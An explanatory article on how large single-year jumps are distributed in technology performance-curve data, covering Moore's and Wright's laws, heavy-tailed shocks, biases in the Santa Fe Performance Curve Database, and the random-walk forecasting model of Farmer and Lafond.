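# The statistical distribution of jump sizes in technology performance data

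## Performance curves, yearly changes and jumps

A performance curve is a time series of a technology's unit cost, or of its performance per unit of cost or another resource. Examples are the yearly prices of a watt of solar capacity, a transistor and a tonne of aluminium. Engineers and economists mostly use these curves to forecast what a technology will cost in ten or twenty years. The same data can also show how much improvement varies around its trend, and how often a single year brings an advance that would normally take five years, or fifty. The Santa Fe Institute has put dozens of such series into a public database, and economists at Oxford have spent about a decade building statistical models of them. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) brings this work together.

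No single number fully describes a technology. A computer, for example, has a speed, a storage capacity, a size and a price. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) uses the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, which is a crude measure but is available for products as different as chemicals, power plants and beer. Most research on yearly changes also uses this measure, so improvement usually appears as a falling curve.

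### Why the changes are in logarithms

A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) and $0.82 in 2013 (Farmer and Lafond, 2015, *How predictable is technological progress?*). On a dollar scale, nearly all of that fall happened early, and a later drop from $2 to $1 would hardly show. On a logarithmic scale, a drop from $2 to $1 is the same size as a drop from $1,000 to $500, because both halve the price.

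The yearly log change is the natural logarithm of this year's value divided by last year's. For example, a cost series of 100, 90, 82 and 50 in four successive years has log changes of about −0.105, −0.093 and −0.495. Small log changes are close to percentage changes (the first two falls are 10% and 9%), but large ones differ more (the last fall is 39%). Successive log changes add up to the log change over the whole period. In this example they sum to −0.693, the logarithm of one half, because the cost halved. Log changes have no units, so yearly changes for solar modules and polystyrene can go into the same sample.

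Two numbers summarise a series of yearly log changes. The drift, µ, is their average, which is negative when cost falls. The cost of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 over 57 years, which gives a drift of −0.136, or a fall of roughly 13% a year. The volatility, K, is the standard deviation of the yearly log changes, and it measures how far a typical year strays from the average. In Farmer and Lafond's data, transistors have a drift of −0.50 and a volatility of 0.24. Primary aluminium has a drift of only −0.02 and a volatility of 0.08, so its price rises in many years.

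### Measuring a jump in years of progress

In the series 100, 90, 82, 50, the yearly drift before the last year was about −0.099. The last change, −0.495, was about five times that, so it was worth about five years of progress. "Years of progress" means the size of a change divided by the yearly drift before it. A jump is a one-year change worth several years of progress at the earlier rate. Because "several" is vague, the word "jump" must always come with the number of years.

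The research group AI Impacts uses a slightly different convention in *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. It subtracts the time that actually passed, so it would count four years here. It also fits a straight line to some series and an exponential to others. With a straight line, the earlier rate in the example is 9 units a year, and the last fall of 32 units equals only 3.6 years of progress at that rate. The choice of curve can therefore matter as much as the data when a jump is modest.

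Expressing a jump in years of progress makes its size easy to picture but does not show how unusual it is. If aluminium makes five years of progress in one year, its log change is −0.10, which is 0.08, or one standard deviation, beyond the drift. If the shocks are Gaussian (they follow a bell curve), a year at least that good occurs about one time in six, so slow, noisy technologies often produce five-year jumps. For transistors, five years of progress in one year would be a log change of −2.5, about eight standard deviations beyond the drift.

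### Moore's law and Wright's law

To talk about deviations one needs a trend to deviate from. Gordon Moore, a former chief executive of the chip maker Intel, is famous for predicting that the number of transistors on an integrated circuit would double every two years. In the general form that Farmer and Lafond study, Moore's law is an exponential fall of cost with time:

p(t) = p(0) · e^(µt)

Here p(t) is the cost in year t and µ is the drift. On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line, and without noise every yearly log change would equal µ.

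Wright's law is older. Theodore Wright proposed it in 1936 from a study of airplane manufacture, and it ties cost to experience instead of the calendar:

p = B · x^(−w)

In this formula, x is cumulative production, the number of units ever made, and B and w are positive constants. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so with w = 0.32, each doubling reduces the cost by about 20%. The usual interpretation is learning by doing, in which producers get better at making a product as they make more of it.

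Wright's law and Moore's law are indistinguishable when cumulative production grows exponentially, as it commonly does. If it grows at a rate g, each year brings the same number of doublings and hence the same proportional fall in cost, so Wright's law becomes Moore's law with µ = −wg. Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979, and Nagy and colleagues found in 62 technologies that the measured values of w cluster tightly around those his formula predicts. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, extended the result to noisy data, where the two laws have the same forecast errors if experience grows steadily.

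This lets researchers study yearly changes without production figures, which are often missing. However, a jump from one year to the next can be ordinary progress when measured against cumulative production. In the small example, the fall from 82 to 50 would lie exactly on a Wright curve with w = 0.32 if cumulative production had grown almost fivefold in the last year. A cost series alone cannot show whether production grew that much.

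Performance can also follow an S-shaped curve, which flattens as it nears an upper limit. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods for extrapolating trends, lists this curve alongside the exponential and the experience curve. Farmer and Lafond cite studies of computing in which performance improved faster than exponentially over many decades. A constant drift is therefore an approximation that works for some decades at a time.

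### What happens after a shock

Actual costs deviate from the trend every year, and forecasts depend heavily on whether they return to it. A trend-stationary model has a fixed trend line plus temporary deviations that do not accumulate. In a random walk with drift, each year adds the drift plus a random shock, and the effect of the shock is permanent. In the small example, the old trend line, extended from 100 at the earlier drift, reaches about 67 in the fifth year. A forecaster using the trend-stationary model therefore expects the cost to rise from 50 to about 67. A forecaster using the random walk starts from 50 and expects one more ordinary year, which gives about 45.

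Each year's shock may also resemble the last, which is called autocorrelation. Farmer and Lafond use θ for the share of last year's shock that carries over into this year. With θ at 0.25, the shock of −0.40 in the example would add another −0.10 the following year and lower the expected cost to 41. Yearly figures are often averages over the year, and averaging can create some of this autocorrelation by making neighbouring changes more alike.

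Researchers choose between such models mainly by hindcasting. They forecast using only data from before a past date, then compare the forecast with what happened. The random walk with drift did well enough in this test for Farmer and Lafond to adopt it.

### Gaussian, exponential and power-law tails

The probability of a jump depends on the tail of the distribution of the shocks, the part far from the average where the extreme values lie. Two distributions can have the same average and standard deviation and look similar in the middle, yet their probabilities in the tail can differ by many orders of magnitude.

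The table compares three kinds of tail with the same standard deviation. Each entry is the chance that one yearly change differs from the drift by at least the stated distance in one chosen direction, such as a fall in cost. Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated the Gaussian figures in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* after a Goldman Sachs executive spoke of 25-standard-deviation moves on several days in a row. The other two rows follow from standard formulas.

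| Tail | 3 standard deviations | 5 standard deviations | 10 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1 in 740 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 10²³ |
| Exponential (Laplace distribution) | 1 in 140 | 1 in 2,400 | 1 in 2.8 million |
| Power law (Student t, 3 degrees of freedom) | 1 in 140 | 1 in 620 | 1 in 4,800 |

In the Gaussian row, the probabilities fall faster and faster. An event at four standard deviations is about 43 times rarer than one at three, and an event at five is about 110 times rarer than one at four. In an exponential tail, each further standard deviation divides the probability by the same factor, here about 4. In a power-law tail, each doubling of the distance divides the probability by a fixed factor, here about 8, so very large changes remain possible in practice.

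The power-law row uses the Student t distribution, which is bell-shaped and has tails that get heavier as its degrees of freedom fall. With 30 or more degrees of freedom, it is hard to tell from a Gaussian. With 3, it has a tail exponent of 3. At a tail exponent of 2 or less, the variance is infinite, so "ten standard deviations" has no meaning. The same boundary appears in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014). Here, "heavy tail" means that extreme values are much more frequent than in a Gaussian with the same standard deviation, so the term covers both lower rows of the table. Some statisticians reserve it for power laws.

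In the three-standard-deviation column, the exponential and the power law are practically tied. At two standard deviations, the Gaussian and the Student t are almost as close (1 in 44 against 1 in 49), so only rare events distinguish the distributions. The 66 series that Farmer and Lafond assembled contain somewhat more than 1,000 yearly changes in total. In a sample of 1,000, the power law predicts between one and two falls beyond five standard deviations, the exponential less than half of one, and the Gaussian practically none.

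A single extreme value can therefore be strong evidence against the Gaussian. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Nassim Taleb recalls partners of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that failed in 1998, excusing their losses as a "10 sigma" event. He argues that the event was better evidence of a wrong model than of bad luck, because such a loss is unremarkable under a heavy-tailed alternative. The numbers in the table support his argument even at five standard deviations. Someone who is initially 99.9% sure that shocks are Gaussian, with the Student t as the only alternative, should be only about 15% sure after one fall of that size.

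Rejecting the Gaussian does not establish a power law. *Heavy Tailed Distributions in Finance* (2015) contains a counterexample with finite variance that produces moves beyond ten standard deviations far more often than a Gaussian does. The argument against the Gaussian also treats the standard deviation as known, which can make short records appear heavy-tailed when they may not be. In the series 100, 90, 82, 50, only two changes precede the large fall, and they are nearly equal. Measured against their spread, the last change is about 46 standard deviations out, but two changes are too few to estimate volatility reliably. The proper correction uses the Student t again, because forecast errors follow that distribution when volatility is estimated from a few data points, even if every shock is Gaussian. With the correction, the chance of so large a fall is about 1 in 120.

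### Three readings of one bad fit

Now suppose the same fall, from 82 to 50, comes at the end of a long record with the same drift. The fall exceeds the drift by 0.40 and can be interpreted in three ways.

The fall may be an ordinary shock. If the volatility estimated from the record is 0.13, the fall is three standard deviations from the mean, and a large enough collection of Gaussian series will contain a few like it. In that case, the chance of another fall as large next year is about 1 in 740.

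The year's fall may be a draw from a heavy-tailed distribution. If the volatility is 0.08, the fall is five standard deviations from the drift. Under a Gaussian, the chance of a fall at least that far from the drift is 1 in 3.5 million. Under the Student t in the table, it is about 1 in 620. Falls twice as far from the drift are also a realistic possibility under the Student t, but almost impossible under the Gaussian.

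The process itself may also have changed. A structural break is a lasting change in the level, drift or volatility of a series, and the forecast depends on which of these changed. If only the level changed, the old drift resumes from the new, lower cost of 50. If the drift changed to −0.495, the chance of another fall at least as large is about one in two, and the expected cost next year is about 30. If the volatility rose to 0.40, that chance is roughly one in six, and a sharp rise in cost is also much more likely than before.

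The same four numbers are therefore consistent with a chance of a repeat anywhere from 1 in 2 to 1 in several hundred, or 1 in millions if one assumes a Gaussian with low volatility. A planner deciding whether to build a factory around the old technology would act differently in each case. Most series have only 15 or 20 yearly points, too few to estimate a tail reliably. Farmer and Lafond therefore pooled the technologies, assuming that all of them follow the same kind of random process, each with its own drift and volatility.

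## What the databases contain and what they leave out

Pooling many short series helps only if the pooled technologies resemble the ones of interest. The main pool is the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database. It contains the data its builders could find, and the gaps affect how many jumps one can count in it.

### The Performance Curve Database

Béla Nagy and his collaborators built the database from research articles, government reports, market research and other published sources. They required each series to keep the same functional unit throughout, such as a tonne of aluminium or a kilowatt-hour, and to give both production and price or cost for at least ten years without a gap. Their analysis covers 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data each, in four groups: chemical, hardware, energy and other.

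Farmer and Lafond took most of their data from the same database and added a few series from elsewhere. They did not need production figures. Their series range from 8 yearly values for sorbitol, a sweetener, to 79 for American milk. When two series described the same technology, they kept one based on quality and length. This left 66 series, and they then dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. The table shows the number of series in their list by sector.

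| Sector | All series | Series kept | Yearly changes in the kept series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals (including metals and fibres) | 43 | 39 | 574 |
| Energy | 10 | 4 | 102 |
| Hardware | 4 | 4 | 104 |
| Consumer goods | 4 | 3 | 62 |
| Food | 4 | 2 | 95 |
| Genomics | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Total | 66 | 53 | 949 |

Chemicals make up almost three quarters of the kept series and 60% of the yearly changes. The median chemical series has only 14 yearly values. Many of the series stop at about the same time because, as Farmer and Lafond explain, the data come from a book the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. The oil crisis began a year later and multiplied the price of oil, the industry's main raw material. If the series had continued to 1975, they would probably contain a cluster of large cost increases. Ending early therefore makes chemical costs look less volatile than they were, though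 it hides sudden rises more than sudden falls.

The 574 yearly changes in the chemical data are also not independent. Manufacturers make polyethylene and vinyl chloride from ethylene, and PVC from vinyl chloride. Each of these chemicals has its own series, so one unusual year for ethylene can appear several times. Even with duplicates removed, the list has two series for low-density polyethylene and two for aluminium. A tail estimate that treats every yearly change as independent will look more precise than it is.

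All the evidence on hardware comes from four products: transistors, DRAM memory chips, hard disks and laser diodes. Long series also carry disproportionate weight in forecast tests. Farmer and Lafond count 8,212 forecasts that their method could make from any past year to any later one, and by their formula the milk series supplies 2,701 of them. They report that giving each technology equal weight does not qualitatively change their results.

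Both papers direct readers to the Santa Fe Institute's website for the data. It is unclear whether the database is still online there, but the 66 series are available in a public copy, Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time* (2023), with values from 1929 to 2013. The units vary a lot. Baselight, a data platform with its own copy, lists urea in 1966 dollars per pound and Danish wind turbines in kroner per kilowatt. Fixed units cancel out in log changes. The age of the data is a bigger limitation, since even the newest values are more than ten years old.

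### Which technologies get into the sample

Nagy and colleagues say they based their choice of technologies on data availability, which favours products that sold well for a long time. In their data, annual production rarely falls by much, so the sample contains few technologies in decline. A product that a cheaper rival drove off the market within five years could not meet the ten-year condition. Each series must also keep a constant functional unit. The unit often changes when a new technology replaces an old one, so the compiler starts a new series, and the step between the two technologies appears in neither.

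These effects lower the measured frequency of jumps. There is also some bias in the other direction, because people take more trouble to record costs that fall dramatically. This may partly explain why the only series from biology is DNA sequencing, which has the fastest average fall of all 66. Nobody can calculate the net effect from the database itself, but it probably understates the frequency of jumps, since whole categories of event are missing.

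Farmer and Lafond tested how much their results depend on which technologies were selected. They removed about half of the technologies at random, repeated this 10,000 times, and found that forecast errors grew with the horizon in the same way. The result therefore does not depend on a few unusual series, but we cannot tell from this test whether it holds for kinds of technology that were never in the sample.

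Removing the 13 series without significant improvement has a clearer effect. Farmer and Lafond used a one-sided t-test, which compares the average yearly fall in cost with the uncertainty of that average. They dropped a series if a technology with no real trend would produce an average fall at least that large more than 10% of the time. With 15 yearly changes, a series passes only if its volatility is less than about 2.9 times its drift, so the test removes slow, noisy series. Six of the ten energy series failed: crude oil, motor gasoline, nuclear electricity, Brazilian ethanol, gas-fired power plants and onshore gas pipelines.

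American corn, which failed the test, has the same drift as primary aluminium, −0.02, but about twice the volatility, 0.17. With Gaussian shocks, corn would make at least five years' worth of progress in about one year out of three, compared with one in six for aluminium. Dropping such series greatly reduces the number of jumps measured in years of progress. It has much less effect on the number measured in standard deviations, because each series is then compared with its own volatility. Leaving these series out is sensible for most purposes, since a good harvest can produce a jump without any technological breakthrough.

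The test can also exclude real breakthroughs, because a technology that makes all its progress in a single year can never pass. Suppose a cost stays flat in 14 of 15 years and falls by a log amount J in the other. The average yearly fall is J/15 and the standard deviation is J/√15. The t statistic is the average divided by the standard deviation and multiplied by √15, which is 1 for any J. The corresponding probability is about 17%, so the series fails the 10% test even if the cost fell by a factor of a thousand. The 13 series that failed are mostly fuels, crops and bulk chemicals, so the rule probably excluded few such breakthroughs here. It would matter more in a collection of technologies chosen for their sudden advances.

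### The missing first years

Calculating a yearly change requires two values, so the first recorded price of a technology never counts as a change. The series also omits anything that came before that price. For example, a series for transistors does not show the switch from vacuum tubes.

Solar modules show how much can be lost. The series that Farmer and Lafond analyse has 34 yearly values, from 1980 to 2013, with a drift of −0.10. Projecting this drift backwards gives a price of roughly $22 a watt in 1980, in 2013 dollars. The price in 1956 was about $1,910, which implies that it fell by a factor of about 86 before the series begins, at an average log rate of about 0.19 a year, nearly twice the later rate. The two end points alone do not show whether this early fall was smooth or came in a few large steps. Farmer and Lafond also cite Funk and Magee, who found fast improvement in technologies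 before their production grew large.

The late start of the data lowers the measured frequency of jumps, perhaps by more than any other bias, because many people use "breakthrough" to mean a sudden advance in the laboratory. Still, the first appearance of a technology is often not a jump in anything that users care about. Early solar cells were useful on satellites but too expensive to lower the general cost of electricity. A new technology often starts out worse than the old one on the main measure and overtakes it later, in years the data cover.

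### What each yearly value measures

Even a complete series has problems, because the recorded number may not be the cost of the same thing each year.

Farmer and Lafond describe most of their data as costs and a few series as prices. A price is the cost multiplied by a markup, so the log change in the price is the log change in the cost plus the log change in the markup. Markups change for reasons that have little to do with technology. A producer without competitors might hold its price steady for three years while its costs fall by 10% a year, then pass on all four years of savings when a rival appears in the fourth year. The cost falls steadily, but the log change in the price is zero for three years and then −0.42. Shortages also affect the data. Nagy and colleagues note that the cost of solar power rose for several years, partly because materials became more expensive, and that industry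 experts expected the rise to be temporary. Using prices for costs generally adds large changes in both directions.

Changes in quality are harder to account for. The database includes television sets, which have improved enormously, and transistors, which on a modern chip have little in common with the separate devices of earlier decades. Statisticians can adjust for quality with hedonic regression, which estimates how much buyers pay for each feature of a product. Farmer and Lafond considered the work prohibitive for so many technologies, and dropping every doubtful series would have left them with little data.

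The lack of quality adjustment has two opposite effects on the count of jumps. If a product suddenly becomes twice as good at an unchanged price, the series misses the jump. But the series also omits gradual quality gains, which makes the drift too small and every price change look larger in years of progress. For example, a product's price might fall by 0.03 a year in log terms while its quality rises by 0.07. If the price falls by 0.15 in one year, the price series shows five years of progress. With that year's usual quality gain included, the change is 0.22 against a drift of 0.10, or about two years. Which effect is larger depends on whether quality improves steadily or in steps.

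Quality improvements can also raise the recorded cost. Cleaner and safer power plants cost more to build and run, so a rise in the cost of coal or nuclear electricity partly reflects these improvements.

Market averages also hide jumps. Suppose that a new process halves the cost of a chemical, and that its share of production rises from zero to 10%, 30%, 60%, 90% and 100% over five years. If the old cost was 100, the average cost in these years is 95, 85, 70, 55 and 50. The log of the best producer's cost fell by 0.69 in one step, but the log of the average cost never fell by more than 0.24 in a year. A database of market averages therefore gives the right frequency of jumps for the economy as a whole, but it understates how often the best available technology jumps, which is what matters to a buyer who can choose the best supplier.

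Finally, Nagy and colleagues write that their data almost certainly contain significant measurement and estimation errors, and they count on the large number of series to keep any bias random. This is a reasonable hope for averages, but it does not help with extreme values, where errors add up instead of cancelling. If the true cost is 100 in three successive years and someone records 80 for the middle one, the logarithm of the recorded cost falls by 0.22 and then rises by the same amount, so one mistake adds two false changes to the tails of the distribution.

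### How yearly averaging changes the shocks

Many of the values in the database are yearly averages. Averaging shrinks the recorded shocks and makes neighbouring changes more alike, even when the underlying cost follows a random walk. Farmer and Lafond cite the economist Holbrook Working, who analysed the effect in 1960.

Suppose the logarithm of the cost moves continuously as a random walk, with a variance of K² per year, and the database records the average of this logarithm for each year. (Averages of the cost itself behave almost the same way when the changes are small.) A shock that arrives when a fraction u of the year has passed affects only the rest of that year, so it moves that year's average by 1 − u of its full size. The next year's average includes the full shock. The shock therefore appears in two successive yearly changes, with a share of 1 − u in the first and u in the second.

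Each recorded change combines shocks from two calendar years. Its variance is the sum of the squared shares over both years:

K² · (∫(1 − u)² du + ∫u² du) = K² · (1/3 + 1/3) = (2/3) · K²

Here and below, u runs from 0 to 1. Two successive recorded changes have one year of shocks in common, so their covariance is

K² · ∫u(1 − u) du = K²/6

Dividing the covariance by the variance gives an autocorrelation of 1/4. In Farmer and Lafond's model, the autocorrelation equals θ/(1 + θ²), so a value of 1/4 means θ is 2 − √3, or about 0.27.

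Farmer and Lafond find the same average in their data. When they estimated θ separately for each technology and set aside eight unreliable estimates, the mean of the other 45 was 0.27. Averaging alone could thus explain the typical autocorrelation, even if real progress does not come in runs. However, the individual estimates have a standard deviation of 0.35, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks. The DNA sequencing series has an estimated θ of 0.26, even though its values come from a single month of each year, September or October, and so cannot have been affected by yearly averaging. With 12 yearly changes, that could easily be chance. Averaging also cannot be the full explanation, because it produces a θ below the 0.63 that best matches the size of the forecast errors.

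Yearly averaging can also split a jump between two recorded changes. Suppose that a cost of 100 falls to 50 on 1 July and is otherwise constant. The yearly averages are 100, 75 and 50, so the recorded log changes are −0.29 and −0.41, and neither shows the full halving. A jump in early January or late December appears almost whole in one yearly change. If jumps come at random times of the year, the larger of the two recorded changes contains on average three quarters of the full jump.

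Averaging therefore reduces the number of jumps that reach a given number of years of progress. The loss is smaller when jumps are measured in standard deviations, because averaging also reduces the recorded volatility, to about 82% of its true value (the square root of 2/3). A typical jump then loses only about 8% of its size relative to the volatility, although one in the middle of the year still loses about 39%. A researcher can recover the full size by adding the two neighbouring changes, if no other large change occurred in those years. Because the recorded volatility is too low, a forecaster who treats the recorded changes as independent will underestimate how far the cost can move over a decade.

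### Collections that measure something else

Several other collections avoid some of these problems by measuring a different quantity. Christopher Magee's group at MIT measures technical performance, which Woo and Magee (2017), in *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion*, define as output divided by price or by another constraint, such as volume. For a battery, this could be the energy stored per dollar or per litre. In 2016 Magee and colleagues published a collection with 71 such metrics for 28 technological domains.

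A metric of this kind captures some of the improvements in quality that a cost series misses, and it can include a device before anyone sells it in large numbers. If the compiler records the best device of each year, old models do not dilute the figures. Such a series has its own bias, though, because a record stands until somebody beats it, so steady work between records can appear as a flat line followed by a step. The collection has 71 metrics for 28 domains, or two or three per domain on average, so a domain is more likely to show a jump in at least one of its metrics than in any single one. Anyone comparing the frequency of jumps in this collection and the Santa Fe database first has to decide whether to count metrics or technologies.

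Energy researchers have instead compiled learning rates, which restate the exponent in Wright's law as a percentage fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production. One of the sources of the Santa Fe database, McDonald and Schrattenholzer (2001), is a collection of this type. Learning rates are convenient for energy models, but studying jumps requires the original series, because fitting one slope to a whole series discards the yearly deviations. A technology that improved smoothly can have the same learning rate as one that improved in two large steps.

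The newest large collection comes from Oxford, where Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) assembled data on 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, for *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*. They find that the S-curves of diffusion, which is how widely people use a technology, have remarkably similar shapes. The collection is almost twice as large as the one of 66 cost series, but cannot replace it because it contains no costs. It is also limited to mature technologies, so it leaves out those that never spread.

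Diffusion also accelerates in a way that a test for jumps would wrongly count as a jump. In Woo and Magee's figures for 18 products in the United States, videotape recorders went on sale in 1965 and at first gained about half a percentage point of households a year, reaching 10% after about 19 years. They reached 30% three years later and 50% two years after that. Each of those five years brought more than a decade of progress at the earlier rate. This is the normal middle part of an S-curve and does not imply any sudden advance in the recorders themselves.

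Woo and Magee tested whether performance improves more slowly once diffusion slows, and found that it does not. They conclude that diffusion slows because the market is saturated. An S-curve in adoption is therefore no reason to expect one in performance.

INET Oxford, the University of Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking, is collecting data on how technologies change for a broader public resource that Our World in Data will host. The project focuses on the energy transition and artificial intelligence. For AI, it will cover how tools spread and how their capabilities improve. The institute's project description doesn't include a launch date.

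## The random-walk model and how it was tested

The researchers who built the Santa Fe database first used it to compare forecasting laws. They modeled each technology's progress as a trend line with noise around it, and the leading laws performed almost equally well. Farmer and Lafond later replaced the trend line with a random walk. In this model, one can use the size of a typical yearly shock to calculate how large a forecast's error should be, then check that figure against historical data.

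### Six laws in a forecasting contest

Nagy and colleagues tested six laws on their 62 technologies. In each law, the logarithm of cost is a linear function of time, production, or both.

| Law | Cost depends on | Result in the hindcasts |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Wright with a lag | Cumulative production up to the previous year | Close to Wright |
| Moore | Time | Close to Wright, slightly worse at long horizons |
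| Goddard | Annual production | Worse at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Annual production and earlier cumulative production | Worse at long horizons |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Large, erratic errors |

Under Goddard's law, all progress comes from economies of scale, so cost depends on annual rather than cumulative production. The law of Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen combines scale with experience, and Nordhaus's law combines experience with time.

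For each technology and each possible past date, the researchers fitted every law to all earlier data and forecast all later years. For the laws that depend on production, they used the target year's actual production, which a real forecaster would also have to predict. Nordhaus's law fitted the past well but forecast badly, which is typical of overfitting. Cumulative production usually rises steadily with time, so a regression can hardly separate their effects. The researchers dropped this law and compared the other five on 37,745 forecast errors, 7,549 for each.

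Each error was the absolute difference between the base-10 logarithms of the forecast and actual costs. The square root of the error grew roughly linearly with the forecast horizon. This square root started between 0.16 and 0.19, depending on the law, and rose by 0.024 to 0.028 a year. A typical forecast was therefore wrong by about 10% after one year, by a factor of 1.5 after ten years, and by a factor of about 3 after twenty.

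Forecast errors grew faster under Moore's law than under Wright's, but the difference was only borderline significant. It was also small compared with the differences between technologies, since the errors varied about ten times more between technologies than between laws. The two laws performed similarly because production grew exponentially, which makes them equivalent. The database contains too few technologies without exponential production growth to tell the laws apart.

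The contest provides little evidence about the distribution of yearly changes because every law in it was a trend-stationary model. Forecasts from a fitted line do not adjust for the latest deviation from it, so the errors were already large at short horizons. In the researchers' forecast for solar electricity, the expected cost drops sharply in the first year because the last observed cost was above the line.

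Nagy and colleagues knew that they could start each forecast from the latest cost, but they kept the fitted lines to be consistent with how earlier authors had presented these laws and because the lines gave more stable errors. Farmer and Lafond started from the latest cost and found that the random-walk model forecasts better on average, especially at short horizons. They judged the model by its forecasts because the standard statistical tests for a random walk are ineffective on such short series.

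### From yearly shocks to forecast errors

Let y(t) be the logarithm of a technology's cost in year t. The random walk with drift is

y(t) = y(t−1) + µ + n(t)

The shocks n(t) are independent of each other and Gaussian, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of K. Applying the equation τ times gives the cost τ years ahead:

y(t+τ) = y(t) + µτ + n(t+1) + n(t+2) + … + n(t+τ)

Shocks accumulate, so next year's shock, n(t+1), is part of every later cost. Variances of independent shocks add, so the sum of τ shocks has variance τK² and standard deviation K√τ. If K is 0.10, this standard deviation is 0.10 after one year and 0.45 after twenty. In a trend-stationary model with known parameters, the error would be no larger after twenty years than after one.

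A forecaster does not know the true drift and has to estimate it. Farmer and Lafond use the average of the last m yearly changes, which they write µ̂. When successive changes are added up, all the intermediate values cancel, so the estimate depends only on the first and last cost in the window:

µ̂ = [y(t) − y(t−m)] / m

The forecast for year t+τ is y(t) + µ̂τ. Subtracting it from the actual value leaves an error with two parts:

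error = τ(µ − µ̂) + n(t+1) + … + n(t+τ)

One part comes from the wrong drift, and the other from future shocks. The average of m independent changes has a variance of K²/m. The forecaster multiplies any mistake in the drift by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ², so this part contributes K²τ²/m. The future shocks contribute τK². The mistake in the drift depends only on past shocks, so the two parts are independent and their variances add:

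variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

Farmer and Lafond credit an earlier version of this result to Sampson, who worked with the true variance in 1991.

With a window of five past changes, the variance of the forecast error is 1.2K² at one year, 10K² at five years and 100K² at twenty. Future shocks and error in the estimated drift contribute equally when the horizon is as long as the window. At twenty years, drift error contributes 80K² and future shocks only 20K². With 33 past changes instead of five, the variance at twenty years would be about 32K². Long forecasts from short records are therefore uncertain mainly because short records give a poor estimate of the drift.

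At one year, by contrast, the shock itself accounts for 1 of the 1.2 units, so one-year errors are the hindcasts' most direct evidence of how often a technology jumps.

A jump also affects the forecasts made after it. Suppose a technology makes four ordinary years of progress and then five years' worth in a single year. The estimated drift over these five years is 1.8 times the ordinary drift, so the forecaster will expect rapid progress until the jump leaves the window. The estimated volatility also rises, from zero to about 1.8 times the ordinary drift if the four earlier years were identical. This widens the error margins for several years, so a second jump in that period would look less unusual than the first.

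### Why Gaussian shocks produce a Student t

An error of 0.2 is large for milk, whose volatility is 0.02, but small for DRAM, whose volatility is 0.38. Pooling their errors therefore requires dividing each one by its technology's volatility, K, and by √(τ + τ²/m), which corrects for the horizon. If K were known, the rescaled errors would follow a standard Gaussian.

In practice the forecaster estimates K from the same m changes. The estimate, K̂, is the square root of

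K̂² = (sum of squared deviations from µ̂) / (m − 1)

For Gaussian shocks, (m − 1)K̂²/K² follows a chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. This is the distribution of a sum of m − 1 squared standard Gaussian variables. A standard Gaussian variable divided by the square root of an independent chi-squared variable over its degrees of freedom has, by definition, a Student t distribution. The unknown K cancels, which leaves

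error / (K̂√(τ + τ²/m)) ~ Student t with m − 1 degrees of freedom

The distribution on the right does not depend on the technology or the forecast horizon, so Farmer and Lafond can put a one-year forecast for beer and a fifteen-year forecast for transistors in the same sample.

This Student t has heavy tails only because K is estimated; the shocks themselves are not heavy-tailed. The five changes in a window sometimes happen to be similar, and in about 9% of windows K̂ is less than half the true volatility. An ordinary shock in the following year then looks very large when measured in units of K̂. With m = 5, the distribution has four degrees of freedom, and an error exceeds five of these estimated units in a given direction about once in 270 forecasts. If the volatility were known, the errors would be Gaussian and would exceed five units in that direction about once in 3.5 million forecasts.

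The difference matters when counting apparent jumps. The 53 series allow 684 one-year forecasts with this window. Even if all shocks were independent and Gaussian, about five of the 684 errors would lie beyond five estimated units in either direction, so finding five such errors would not be evidence that technological progress has heavy-tailed shocks. The benchmark also makes real heavy tails harder to detect, because moderately heavy-tailed shocks add few extreme errors to those already expected.

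Longer windows reduce the effect, but slowly in the far tail. With 30 past changes, the chance of an error beyond five estimated units in one direction is still about 1 in 80,000, some 45 times the Gaussian figure. A window of three changes gives a Student t with two degrees of freedom, whose variance is infinite, so Farmer and Lafond need at least four changes to compare average squared errors.

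For windows of four or more, the expected squared error in units of K̂² is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The factor in front is the variance of the Student t. It equals 2 when m is 5, so the expected value is 2.4 at one year and 200 at twenty years. Farmer and Lafond compare this curve with their hindcasts.

### Shocks that carry over into the next year

The simple random walk predicts errors that are too small. Farmer and Lafond therefore extend it so that part of each shock carries over into the following year:

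y(t) − y(t−1) = µ + v(t) + θv(t−1)

The new shocks v(t) are again independent and Gaussian, with variance σ². The yearly changes now have variance K² = (1 + θ²)σ², and a shock eventually moves the cost by 1 + θ times its original size.

This equation gives the simple random walk when θ = 0 and the yearly changes of a trend-stationary model with independent deviations e(t) when θ = −1. Those changes are µ + e(t) − e(t−1), so the next year's change cancels the whole shock. Estimates of θ are therefore evidence on whether costs return to a fixed trend.

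Of the 45 usable estimates of θ, 35 are positive, which suggests that most of the costs do not return to a fixed line. Of the eight estimates that Farmer and Lafond set aside, five are at −1 (Japanese beer, carbon black, paraxylene, phenol and sorbitol) and three are at the opposite limit. A value of −1 would mean that a cost does return to a fixed line, but none of the five series has more than 18 values, and estimates from such short series often reach the limit by chance. Yearly averaging alone can produce a θ of about 0.27, so the positive estimates are also less informative about progress itself.

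Carry-over increases the errors of a forecaster who ignores it. Farmer and Lafond keep the simple forecast, y(t) + µ̂τ, and derive its error variance when θ is not zero:

σ²[−2θ + (1 + 2(m−1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)]

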